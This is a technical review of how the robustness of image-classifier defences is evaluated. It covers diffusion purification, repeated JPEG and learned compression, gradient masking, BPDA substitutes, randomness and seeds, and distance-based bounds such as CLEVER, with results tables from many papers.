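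Lee and Kim (2023) questioned both choices in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. The adjoint method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver, so they instead took gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Under PGD with EOT, this lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, so it was a much weaker test of this randomised defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack, with an additional loss at intermediate purification steps, and lowered accuracy to 46.88%.

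Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed gradients through the full purifier. They used gradient checkpointing to save memory, storing the intermediate images and recalculating everything else when needed. Accuracy was 45.83% with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step, 45.64% with twice as many samples, and 46.16% with twice as many steps. These differences are within the variation between repeated tests.

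| Evaluation | Does the attacker know the noise? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | no | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | no | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | no | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | no | 45.83% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, as cited by Liu and Wei | yes | 16.8% |

The purifiers and test images differ slightly between the rows, but the two large drops have different causes. The fall of about 25 points from 70.64% to 45.83% came from better attacks under the original rules, so the first evaluation overestimated the defence. The further fall of 29 points came from telling the attacker the noise, so 45.83% may still be accurate for an attacker who lacks that information.

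### DiffBreak's case against single-run tests

*DiffBreak* blames inaccurate gradients and tests that purify each adversarial image only once. Its central theorem is the basis for the claim that gradient attacks act mainly on the diffusion model. The network's weights are fixed, but its behaviour at each denoising step depends on the image it receives, so changing the input affects every step. The theorem describes this as if the attacker were choosing the network's weights.

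This is a good reason not to assume that a purifier always returns a natural image of the right class. But the theorem mostly restates how gradients pass through a chain of operations, and it doesn't show how often an attack will succeed.

The *DiffBreak* team also found several faults in earlier gradient calculations:

- Some attacks used so few EOT samples that the average gradient was very noisy.
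- A widely used software library rounded the time steps, so the gradient calculation could use different steps from the purifier.
- For guided purifiers, the code left out the gradient through the guidance.

The last fault was especially serious for MimicDiffusion, the purifier that uses the adversarial image only as guidance. With the missing gradient restored, its accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purified copies. The classifier labelled all 128 copies correctly in only 2.73% of cases.

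Corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy in a single-run test to 48.05%, from a previously reported 62.11%. Others had already reached 46%, although the attack here used only 10 steps. Testing each image more than once made a larger difference than correcting the gradients.

A single run gives a poor estimate of how often an adversarial image succeeds, because an image that fools the defence in half of all runs has an even chance of counting as a failed attack. *DiffBreak* therefore reports two other measures. For worst-case accuracy, the attack succeeds if any of several purified copies gets the wrong label. For majority-vote accuracy, the defence purifies several copies and returns the most common label. The tests used ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with 256 images from each dataset.

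| Purifier, dataset and classifier | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, DeiT-S | 21.09% | 32.81% |

Majority-vote accuracy can't be lower than worst-case accuracy for the same copies, so part of the gap between the columns follows from how the two measures are defined. The vote is still a practical improvement because it stops one unlucky run from determining the label.

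Another attack in the paper, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, reduced majority-vote accuracy to between 0% and 3.13%. It limits the LPIPS distance to 0.05 but not the change to each pixel value. This attack budget differs from the one used in the table, so the results can't be compared.

### Unknown seeds and repeated submissions

A real attacker would not normally know the seed, since a server can draw new noise after the image arrives. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* considers the fixed-seed setting realistic only if the attacker learns the seed or the random-number generator's starting state. The 23.7% figure is useful for studying how much the purifier removes, but it does not predict how often an attack would succeed with a single submitted image.

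However, an attacker may be able to submit the same image many times. If each run gives the wrong label with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that this makes a randomised defence less secure than a deterministic version of it. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

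Whether the argument applies depends on how many failed attempts the system allows. A login page can block someone after ten failures. *DiffBreak* points out that spam and phishing filters often have no such limit, and one success may be all the attacker needs.

The worst-case measure can also be too harsh. In the protocol that *DiffBreak* adapts, the evaluator checks several purified copies at every step of the attack and stops at the first error. With ten copies and 100 steps, one picture has up to 1,000 chances to fail. A purifier that made an accidental mistake in one run out of 1,000 would fail on 63% of pictures, even if the attack had no effect. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) warn that counting the first error overstates an attack's success. They save the finished adversarial image and test it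 separately with new noise.

### Averaging the decisions

Du and colleagues define the defended classifier as the average of its scores over all possible purifications, and approximate that average with 50 runs. EOT follows the gradient of the same average, so it is no longer a transfer attack. Their attack also computes exact gradients through each purification.

| Purifier on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, 1 run | Clean accuracy, 50 runs | Robust accuracy, 1 run | Robust accuracy, 50 runs |
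|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score SDE, the type used in DiffPure | 89.00% | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DDPM | 85.69% | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |

Averaging raised accuracy on clean images because it removed accidental errors. It lowered accuracy on attacked images, probably because the attack was designed for the average and the defence no longer benefited from lucky runs.

The 42.75% is close to the 39.45% that *DiffBreak* measured with a majority vote and a larger classifier. Both are well above the 16.8% and 23.7% from fixed-seed tests, even though averaging leaves the attacker no seed to guess. This suggests that combining many noisy purifications gives some real protection, and that the randomness residual is not all masking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both attacks estimated the average gradient from a limited number of runs.

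Some designers now add randomness deliberately. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, use more noise before and during denoising, and steer the output into a ring around the original image, neither too close nor too far. They conjecture that the extra noise helps to deceive white-box attacks, but say the defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, measured with AutoAttack. This figure may be too high, since Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure. A fixed-seed test would show how much of the reported robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

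*PurSAMERE* (2026) presents another purifier and reports its accuracy under a deterministic BPDA attack and under BPDA with EOT. Comparing the two results makes the role of randomness easier to see, but BPDA may overstate robustness in either case. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA but 46.84% when the attacker took gradients through the shortened purifier.

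## Small distances and the quality of the attacker's gradients

A deterministic defence can misdirect an attack, just as random choices can, even if its output looks exactly like its input. The attacker relies on the derivative of the defence, which a distance between two images doesn't measure. Two functions can have almost equal values everywhere and completely different derivatives.

### Two defences that barely change the image

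Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest multiple of 1/255. This changes each value by at most 0.5/255. But the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of the whole pipeline is too, and PGD stays at its starting point. The defence would still leave an adversarial image loaded from an ordinary file unchanged, because the file already stores pixel values as multiples of 1/255.

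A second defence has a derivative everywhere, but a misleading one. It replaces each pixel value x with

g(x) = x + (1/255) · sin(2000x)

This moves a value by at most 1/255, which a person would not notice. The slope is

g′(x) = 1 + (2000/255) · cos(2000x)

and ranges from about −6.8 to 8.8. The ripple repeats every 0.8/255, so the slope changes sign twice within less than one step of an ordinary image file.

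If the pixel values are spread evenly across the ripple, the slope is negative for about 46% of them. A gradient step moves those values in the wrong direction and the other 54% in the right one, so only about 8% of the intended effect remains. A full attack on the linear classifier described earlier, with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, shifts the score by 96, while one full-sized gradient step through the rippled defence would shift it by about 8. An attacker who ignored the defence and moved every pixel value in the right direction would still shift the score by at least 72, because the ripple can reduce each change by at most 2/255.

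Athalye and colleagues count both cases as shattered gradients. Their definition also covers differentiable operations when following the gradient does not increase the classifier's loss overall.

### What a small distance establishes

A small distance between input and output does say something about the attack. The surviving perturbation, g(x′) − g(x), differs from the original one only by the changes that the defence makes to the two images. The triangle inequality therefore gives

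d(g(x), g(x′)) ≥ d(x, x′) − d(x, g(x)) − d(x′, g(x′))

If the defence changes the clean and adversarial images much less than the attack changed the clean one, most of the perturbation must remain. The rippled defence changes a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.217, so a perturbation of the maximum length, 1.74, is still at least 1.30 long after the defence. If such a defence withstands white-box PGD in front of an unprotected classifier, the likely reason is that the attacker's gradients are poor. The bound gives no information about diffusion purifiers, because they change images so much that it is negative.

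A defence that changes pixel values only slightly must also have an average slope close to 1 over longer distances. Between two pixel values 8/255 apart, the average slope must lie between 0.875 and 1.125 for the rounding defence and between 0.75 and 1.25 for the rippled one. Over the attacker's whole budget, the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, therefore describes either defence better than the defence's own derivative does.

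A small distance is therefore a reason to try BPDA with the identity as the backward-pass substitute. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can help even when the defence is differentiable, if the substitute gives a more useful gradient. They used the identity against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, which rounds to fewer levels. Their attacks on the group of defences that includes these two produced the chosen wrong label every time.

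Some defences need a different substitute. Thermometer encoding, for example, outputs a row of ones and zeros for each pixel value rather than an image. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. The designers' own attack had left the defence with 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, while the attack with ramps left it with 1% at about half that ε.

Wang and colleagues found that the identity works relatively well against blurring filters and JPEG, which largely preserve the input's structure, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which make stronger changes even to clean images. They compared maps of each purifier's responses rather than distances between images, so applying their finding to distances is an inference.

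A large distance doesn't rule out using the identity as a substitute for the defence, though. A defence that adds the same bold pattern to every picture moves them all a long way, but has the same derivative as the identity. A more direct check is to run the defence on x and on x + δ and subtract the first output from the second. If the difference is close to δ for perturbations about as large as the budget, the identity is a reasonable substitute.

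Distances between images cannot reveal a mistake in the attacker's code. *CLIPure* (2025) concerns a purifier that adjusts an image's embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP computes from the image, to make the embedding more probable. Each adjustment follows a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs second derivatives. The paper describes an evaluation that omitted them and so hid the defence's weakness. A black-box attack might have exposed the error by outperforming the white-box attack.

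### Repeated compression

Learned image compression is a way to test these ideas on real defences. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, April 2025) compared JPEG with two learned codecs to examine whether codecs that preserve what people notice also remove adversarial perturbations. ELIC aims for low distortion at a given file size, and HiFiC also aims to make its output look realistic.

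They placed each codec in front of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and tried five attacks. Most tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. In their "black-box" tests, the attacker took gradients through the classifier alone. In the white-box tests, the gradients also passed through the codec, with a differentiable approximation in place of JPEG's rounding.

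A single round of compression gave little protection in the white-box tests. Under an iterative gradient attack at ε = 8/255, similar to PGD but without the random start, ResNet50 accuracy was between 96% and 98% when the attacker ignored the codec. When the attacker included the codec in the attack, accuracy fell to 21% with JPEG, 28% with ELIC and 20% with HiFiC.

They then compressed and decompressed each picture several times in a row. The attacker's gradients passed through every round.

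| Rounds | JPEG | ELIC | HiFiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 15.5% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| 7 | 96.1% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| 50 | 99.0% | – | – |

The learned codecs start lower here than in the single-round test, apparently because these runs used milder compression. Their results stop at seven rounds because the gradient calculation became too large. With JPEG, accuracy on clean images was still 99.4% after 50 rounds. On 1,000 images from the full ImageNet set, more rounds also helped, but accuracy was lower throughout.

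Räber and colleagues concluded that repeated compression makes the defence significantly more effective, and that JPEG offered the most practical balance between robustness and image quality. But their results show a sign of gradient masking. After 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 99.4% at ε = 4/255 and 99.0% at both 8/255 and 16/255, so quadrupling ε lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

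They described how the defended images looked after three rounds but did not report how far these were from the clean or adversarial images. JPEG blurred the example image and added artefacts, ELIC produced black and red patches, and the strongest HiFiC setting brightened the image and removed most of its colour.

The only distances in the study are the lengths of the perturbations from two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Both search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The codecs resisted these attacks more easily than they resisted PGD, and Räber and colleagues suggest that this may be because the perturbations were minimal. That is plausible, since an image just across a decision boundary needs only a small change to cross back.

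The lengths also show that the Carlini–Wagner attack missed many adversarial images. In the white-box test on HiFiC and the ResNet50, it left 59.6% accuracy with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 16, and raising the limit to 32 made no difference. PGD at ε = 8/255 left 21.6%. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, such a PGD perturbation cannot be longer than 12.2, assuming both attacks use pixel values from 0 to 1. Many of the images still classified correctly after the Carlini–Wagner attack therefore had perturbations well within its limit that would cause misclassification.

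### Attacking through fewer rounds

In August 2025, *Keep It Real*, a paper by the same group, re-examined the claim. Räber and colleagues kept the repeated JPEG defence but computed PGD attacks, with a budget of 8/255, through fewer rounds of JPEG than the defence used.

| Rounds in the attack | Rounds in the defence | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% | 69.92% |
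| 10 | 50 | 58.76% | 69.92% |
| 5 | 50 | 43.56% | 69.92% |
| 1 | 50 | 7.10% | 69.92% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50% | 71.54% |
| 25 | 1 | 68.14% | 71.54% |
| 25 | 0 | 78.94% | 80.64% |

Fifty rounds of JPEG protected the classifier hardly better than one once the attacker stopped computing gradients through all fifty. Accuracy depended almost entirely on how many rounds the attacker used to compute gradients. An attack computed through 25 rounds was so weak that the classifier kept 78.94% accuracy even without a codec. Räber and colleagues attribute the earlier result mainly to gradient masking.

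This is probably linked to distance. Compressing a JPEG image again at the same setting should change it little. Clean accuracy is consistent with this, at 71.54% after one round, 69.94% after ten and 69.92% after fifty. If the outputs after one round and after fifty are close together, one round can stand in for all fifty, just as the identity can stand in for a defence that barely changes its input. This is an inference, because neither paper reports distances between the rounds.

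In the re-evaluation, Räber and colleagues applied this test to JPEG and to CRDR, a learned codec with an adjustable realism setting. For CRDR, attacks that used fewer rounds than the defence were again stronger than attacks that matched it, so they conclude that CRDR also masks gradients to some extent. They did not apply the test to ELIC or HiFiC, so masking is only a likely explanation for the smaller gains those two codecs showed in April.

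### Hyperprior and the random-gradient control

Räber and colleagues also compared attacks on a single round of compression. One of the codecs was Hyperprior, which its designers trained for low distortion. The table gives ResNet50 accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The two attacks on the right are BPDA with different substitutes, and the trained substitute is a U-Net that imitates the codec.

| Codec | No attack | White-box PGD | Identity substitute | Trained substitute |
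|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

The attack with the trained substitute ran for 100 steps and the other two for 10, so part of its advantage over the identity may come from the extra steps.

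White-box PGD had no effect on Hyperprior, but an attacker who didn't know about the codec reduced accuracy to 48.76%. When an attacker with less knowledge does better, that is another of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Both substitutes reduced accuracy much further.

To check whether Hyperprior's gradients carried any information, Räber and colleagues replaced them with random vectors. They ran both versions of the attack for 400 steps on 5,000 images. Accuracy before the attack was 79.20%.

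| Budget | Accuracy with Hyperprior's own gradients | Accuracy with random gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.06% | 79.10% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 79.22% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 78.74% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 76.58% |

The codec's own gradients did no more damage than random vectors, and slightly less with the two larger budgets. This control takes little compute and works for any differentiable defence. If real gradients do no better than random ones, high robust accuracy under that attack is not evidence that the defence removes anything.

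The identity attack worked best against the codecs that least reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images. After the attack, the classifier kept 14% of its clean accuracy with Hyperprior and 27% with JPEG, but between 67% and 91% with the other codecs. A codec that leaves clean accuracy high probably changes images less, so the pattern fits the idea that the identity works better when distances are small. But Räber and colleagues did not report the distances, and clean accuracy is a poor proxy for them because a classifier can tolerate some kinds of large change but not others.

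When the identity attack fails, the defence may still be weak. HiFiC kept 44.65% accuracy under it but only 11.83% under ordinary white-box PGD.

Räber and colleagues trained their substitute, the U-Net, to reproduce the codec's output pixel by pixel, on clean pictures and on pictures with added noise. Low training error shows that its outputs are close to the codec's, but as with any other approximation, close outputs don't guarantee useful derivatives. For Hyperprior, the U-Net was useful because its derivatives differed from the codec's own.

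The U-Net attack failed against Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier. On 100 images at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 68% before the attack and 69% after it. Räber and colleagues think the U-Net failed to capture the large random variation in the purifier's output. They judged the attack comparable to random noise even at a budget of 64/255. But accuracy at that budget was 12% under the attack and 27% under noise, so the gradients may have carried a little information.

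They then attacked a version of the purifier with only nine denoising steps, using PGD with EOT and gradients through the whole defence. On 64 initially correctly classified images at ε = 8/255, accuracy averaged 28.1% over the later attack steps. This corresponds to about 20% of all images, given the purifier's clean accuracy. The sample is small, but the contrast with 69% shows how misleading a failed substitute can be.

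### CRDR and the shape of the loss

White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of CRDR with high realism to 35.88% at ε = 4/255 and was more effective than either substitute. CRDR's own gradients were therefore informative, unlike Hyperprior's, which were completely masked.

Partial gradient masking remains possible. Räber and colleagues tried an attack that runs CRDR at its high-realism setting but takes gradients through the same codec at another setting. At ε = 4/255 it left 34.50% accuracy, slightly below the 35.88% left by the attack with the true gradients. At 8/255 the two attacks left 21.18% and 23.92%. At 16/255 the attack with the trained substitute was the strongest of these attacks and left 7.98%, while the one with the true gradients left 13.93%. Räber and colleagues suggest that large perturbations take the image outside the range the codec was trained for, where its gradients become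 less useful.

Another attack maximised the distance between the codec's input and output, measured as mean squared error, instead of trying to change the label. It was less effective than PGD at fooling the classifier when the codec was high-realism CRDR or HiFiC. At ε = 4/255, high-realism CRDR kept 55.67% accuracy, about 20 points more than under PGD, although the distance attack ran for twice as many steps. HiFiC kept 59.20%, compared with 11.83% under PGD.

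Räber and colleagues also plotted how the loss varies around attacked images and summarised each surface by the standard deviation of the loss. An attacker can follow the slope of a smooth surface, but a spiky one has many small peaks and dips that make the slope an unreliable guide at each step.

| System | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| classifier alone | 0.0544 |
| with low-realism CRDR | 0.3343 |
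| with high-realism CRDR | 0.3156 |

The deviation was slightly lower with high realism than with low realism, and Räber and colleagues take this as evidence that realism does not add to gradient masking. Both codecs still had surfaces about six times as variable as that of the classifier alone, and the researchers accept that both may mask gradients to some degree.

The standard deviation is also an imperfect measure of spikiness. A smooth, steep slope has a high standard deviation but gives the attacker excellent gradients. A tiny, rapid ripple like the one in the sine example would barely change the standard deviation, even though it could reverse the gradient at almost half the points. The similar figures for the two settings therefore don't show that their gradients are equally useful.

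### Realism and low distortion

Räber and colleagues argue that realism, rather than low distortion, makes a codec hard to attack. A realistic codec avoids artefacts that can cause misclassification. It also generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, which may cover any remaining perturbation. They say that too little distortion preserves the perturbation and too much destroys the content, whereas more realism increased robust accuracy at every setting they tried.

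The best evidence comes from codecs with an adjustable realism setting, because realism can be changed while the rest of the codec stays the same. With CRDR, one such codec, raising the realism increased ResNet50 accuracy from 16.30% to 34.50% under the strongest attack tried at ε = 4/255. With MRIC, another adjustable codec, accuracy rose from 26.68% to 39.00%, although MRIC was tested against fewer kinds of attack.

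Part of the gain is unrelated to attacks, since higher realism also raised CRDR's accuracy on clean images from 46.02% to 61.72%. An advantage remains after accounting for this, because accuracy under attack rose from 35% to 56% of clean accuracy for CRDR and from 51% to 62% for MRIC.

Comparisons between different codecs are less consistent. At ε = 4/255, a version of ELIC trained for low distortion kept 16.43% accuracy, while the realistic HiFiC kept 11.83%. At 8/255 the order reversed, with 4.98% for ELIC and 6.65% for HiFiC. These codecs differ in design and in how strongly they compress, so neither result isolates the effect of realism.

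Most of the headline figures come from PGD with only ten steps. Longer attacks on 5,000 images reduced both the accuracy of CRDR and the benefit of realism:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
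| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, the gap between the two settings shrank from 19.9 points to 11.5. At 8/255, it shrank from 15.8 points to 4.9, so more than two thirds of the apparent benefit came from stopping the attack too early. The high-realism accuracy at 8/255 still fell by a point when the number of steps doubled from 200 to 400, and a longer attack might reduce it further.

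Räber and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 1.30% with 400 steps and ε = 16/255. They argue that a defence relying on masking would also resist large budgets, as Hyperprior did, and that CRDR's robustness at smaller budgets is therefore more likely to be genuine. This is good evidence against complete masking. But an attack with noisy gradients can still succeed when it has a large budget and many steps, and yet miss the rarer adversarial images within a small budget. The 19.22% at ε = 4/255 is therefore best read as an upper bound.

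Räber and colleagues also tested CRDR with high realism on eleven leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Adding it lowered the accuracy of all eleven models at every budget. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on clean images and by 3.9 to 6.0 points at ε = 4/255. The most accurate model at that budget fell from 70.66% to 66.76%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that CRDR removes much of a worst-case perturbation, because a smaller perturbation should help a robust classifier too. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard features that robust models rely on, or that those models may have adapted too closely to images with no noise or with PGD noise, but they tested neither explanation. The codec could still be shortening perturbations while harming the image enough to outweigh the benefit, but the results show no sign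 of a net gain.

The paper cannot show whether realism works by bringing images closer to the originals, because it describes realism and distortion by the codecs' training settings instead of measured distances. It cites a proof by Blau and Michaeli that codecs face a trade-off between realism and distortion. The high-realism version of CRDR therefore probably produces images further from the clean ones than the low-realism version does, yet it is more robust. If so, this is another case where distance from the clean image doesn't explain robustness, but the distances would have to be measured to confirm it.

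One figure in the paper shows the perturbation that survives the codec, which is the difference between the codec's outputs for a clean and an attacked image. Räber and colleagues multiplied this difference by 3 and the original adversarial noise by 10 to make the details visible. The smaller factor may mean that the codec enlarged the perturbation, but they don't report the length of the difference or the noise. Measuring both lengths at each realism setting would show whether more realism makes the codec shrink adversarial perturbations.

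## How the attack and the reference image shape the measured distances

The length of the perturbation that survives a defence depends on the perturbation that went in. Researchers usually take x′ from an attack, so their distances reflect the attack as well as the defence. The distances also depend on the image the attacker starts from, which is not always the original.

### What a budget fixes in advance

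Tramèr and colleagues distinguish attacks that work within a budget, such as PGD, from attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation, such as Carlini–Wagner. The second kind maximises

L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

and searches for the λ that gives the shortest successful perturbation.

When an attack has a perturbation budget ε, d(x, x′) depends mostly on ε and the number of pixel values. A single-step attack moves almost every value by exactly ε, so on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the ℓ2 distance is close to 1.74 whatever the defence. Liu and Wei's four attacks differed in strength, but all produced images at distances between 1.03 and 1.19 from the clean ones.

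With a smallest-perturbation attack, d(x, x′) is an outcome of the attack, and it is larger when the attacker has to alter the image more to change its label. But these adversarial images lie just across a decision boundary, so a defence can look better against them than against PGD images, as the codecs described earlier did.

### When the attack has failed

If a defence's gradient is zero everywhere, PGD never leaves its random starting point. The "adversarial" image is then the clean image plus uniform noise, at a distance of about 1.00 on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei's real attacks produce similar distances, so d(x, x′) would hardly reveal the failure.

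The surviving perturbation would be misleading too. A researcher whose attack had failed against the imaginary defence that leaves only 164 directions untouched would measure a contraction rate of about 0.23, and might conclude that the defence removes most of the attack. But a perturbation confined to those 164 directions would pass through unchanged.

Some attack failures are visible in the attack's records. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single image, because the attacker's objective should improve on most steps. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, sorted failures by how they disrupt the attack's search and proposed six indicators that detect them automatically. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models.

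### Averages over successful attacks

Researchers who use a smallest-perturbation attack must decide how to treat images on which the attack fails. Leaving these images out of the average distance excludes the ones that are hardest to attack. In this invented example, two attacks search for small perturbations against the same defence.

| Image | True smallest distance | Thorough attack | Weak attack |
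|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | fails |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | fails |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | fails |
| average over successes | | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The weak attack appears to need less than half the distance that the thorough attack needs, although it did worse on every image. One solution is to average only over the images that both attacks fooled. There are two such images, and the averages are 0.25 for the thorough attack and 0.35 for the weak one. Another solution is to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which is 0.9 for the thorough attack and infinite for the weak one. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports medians and leaves out the curve of any attack that succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

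The same selection affects the surviving perturbation under a budgeted attack. Successes come disproportionately from images that are easy to attack and from images where the defence left more of the perturbation in place. Averaging over successes alone will therefore tend to overstate how much usually survives, and averaging over failures alone will tend to understate it.

### The smallest distance that fools a model

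A model is more robust when the smallest distance from a clean image to an adversarial one is larger, so a reliable estimate of that distance would be direct evidence about a defence. But an adversarial image at distance 0.5 proves only that the smallest distance is 0.5 or less. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks give an upper bound on the smallest distance, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

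Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score in 2018 to estimate the lower bound without running an attack. If the correct label's score leads the next one by m, and this lead can change by at most K per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label. For example, if m is 2 and K is 4, the label is safe up to a distance of 0.5. CLEVER estimates K from the gradients at randomly sampled points near the image.

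Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c, with c = 255

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number. Like the earlier rounding defence, the staircase barely changes the image but has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Judging from the samples, K therefore appears to be zero, which would mean that no perturbation could change the label.

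CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. Random samples will miss ramps that are narrow enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, a sample must miss the ramps in all 3,072 values at once, and for this to happen 99.9% of the time, the ramps could take up only about one three-millionth of each step. The example is artificial, but Goodfellow also noted that rounding errors in a computer can remove gradients without warning, and CLEVER cannot detect this.

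*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answered part of the criticism by arguing that CLEVER avoids one source of vanishing gradients because it uses the network's raw scores, and that sampling many perturbed images probably takes CLEVER outside small masked regions. It accepted that layers without a usable derivative, such as bit-depth reduction, remained a concern. Goodfellow ran no experiment, so his paper does not show how often CLEVER went wrong in practice.

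*The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* (Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman, 2019) shows how much the upper bound can depend on the attack. Its attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The paper compares this with IFGSM, an iterative gradient attack that starts at the clean image. The table gives the ℓ∞ distance needed to make the model misclassify 90% of 1,000 images, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

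| Dataset and model | LogBarrier | IFGSM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.227 | 0.460 |
| MNIST, masked gradients | 0.195 | failed |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.285 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, masked gradients | 0.153 | failed |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.096 | 0.138 |

For the adversarially trained MNIST model, the distance measured with IFGSM was more than twice as long as the one measured with LogBarrier. Using IFGSM alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness.

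Finlay and colleagues also tested models whose gradients they had masked by rescaling the network's scores. Rescaling leaves every decision boundary in place, so the true distances should be the same as for the undefended model. But on CIFAR-10, the distance found by their attack, LogBarrier, rose about twentyfold, from 0.008 to 0.153. They wrote that LogBarrier easily overcomes masking, but its distances were evidently much less precise on the masked model.

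IFGSM was sometimes a stronger attack than LogBarrier. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, IFGSM fooled 54.9% of images within 8/255, compared with 48.1% for LogBarrier. Taking the shorter of the two distances for each image would give a tighter bound than either attack alone.

A proof can supply the missing lower bound. Finlay and colleagues also attacked an MNIST model whose training method guarantees that perturbations of up to 0.1 fool it on at most 5.82% of images. Neither attack fooled it on more than 3%, so the highest possible rate lies between the rate the attacks reached and 5.82%.

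Stronger attacks have appeared since these results. Even in 2019, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* reported harmful perturbations up to ten or a hundred times smaller than those of earlier attacks on defended models. It measured them by the number of changed values or the sum of the changes.

### Defences that act before publication

Some defences alter an image before its owner publishes it, so the attacker starts from the defended clean image g(x). In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) add a small change that pushes the image away from likely errors. They measure the attacker's budget from the published image. If the defence and the attack each move a pixel value by ε in the same direction, the result is 2ε from the original, which is 16/255 in their CIFAR-10 tests and 8/255 in their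 ImageNet tests.

In such a study, d(x, x′) can exceed the budget even when the attacker has kept to the rules, because the size of the attack is d(g(x), x′). Measuring the budget from the original image instead would allow the attacker a different set of images. For example, if the defence had raised a pixel value by the full ε, the attacker could lower it by up to 2ε but could not raise it.

With its budget fixed at 8/255, the defence raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 88.1% under PGD at 8/255, and from 38.0% to 60.3% under PGD at 16/255. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 only from 0.0% to 0.4%.

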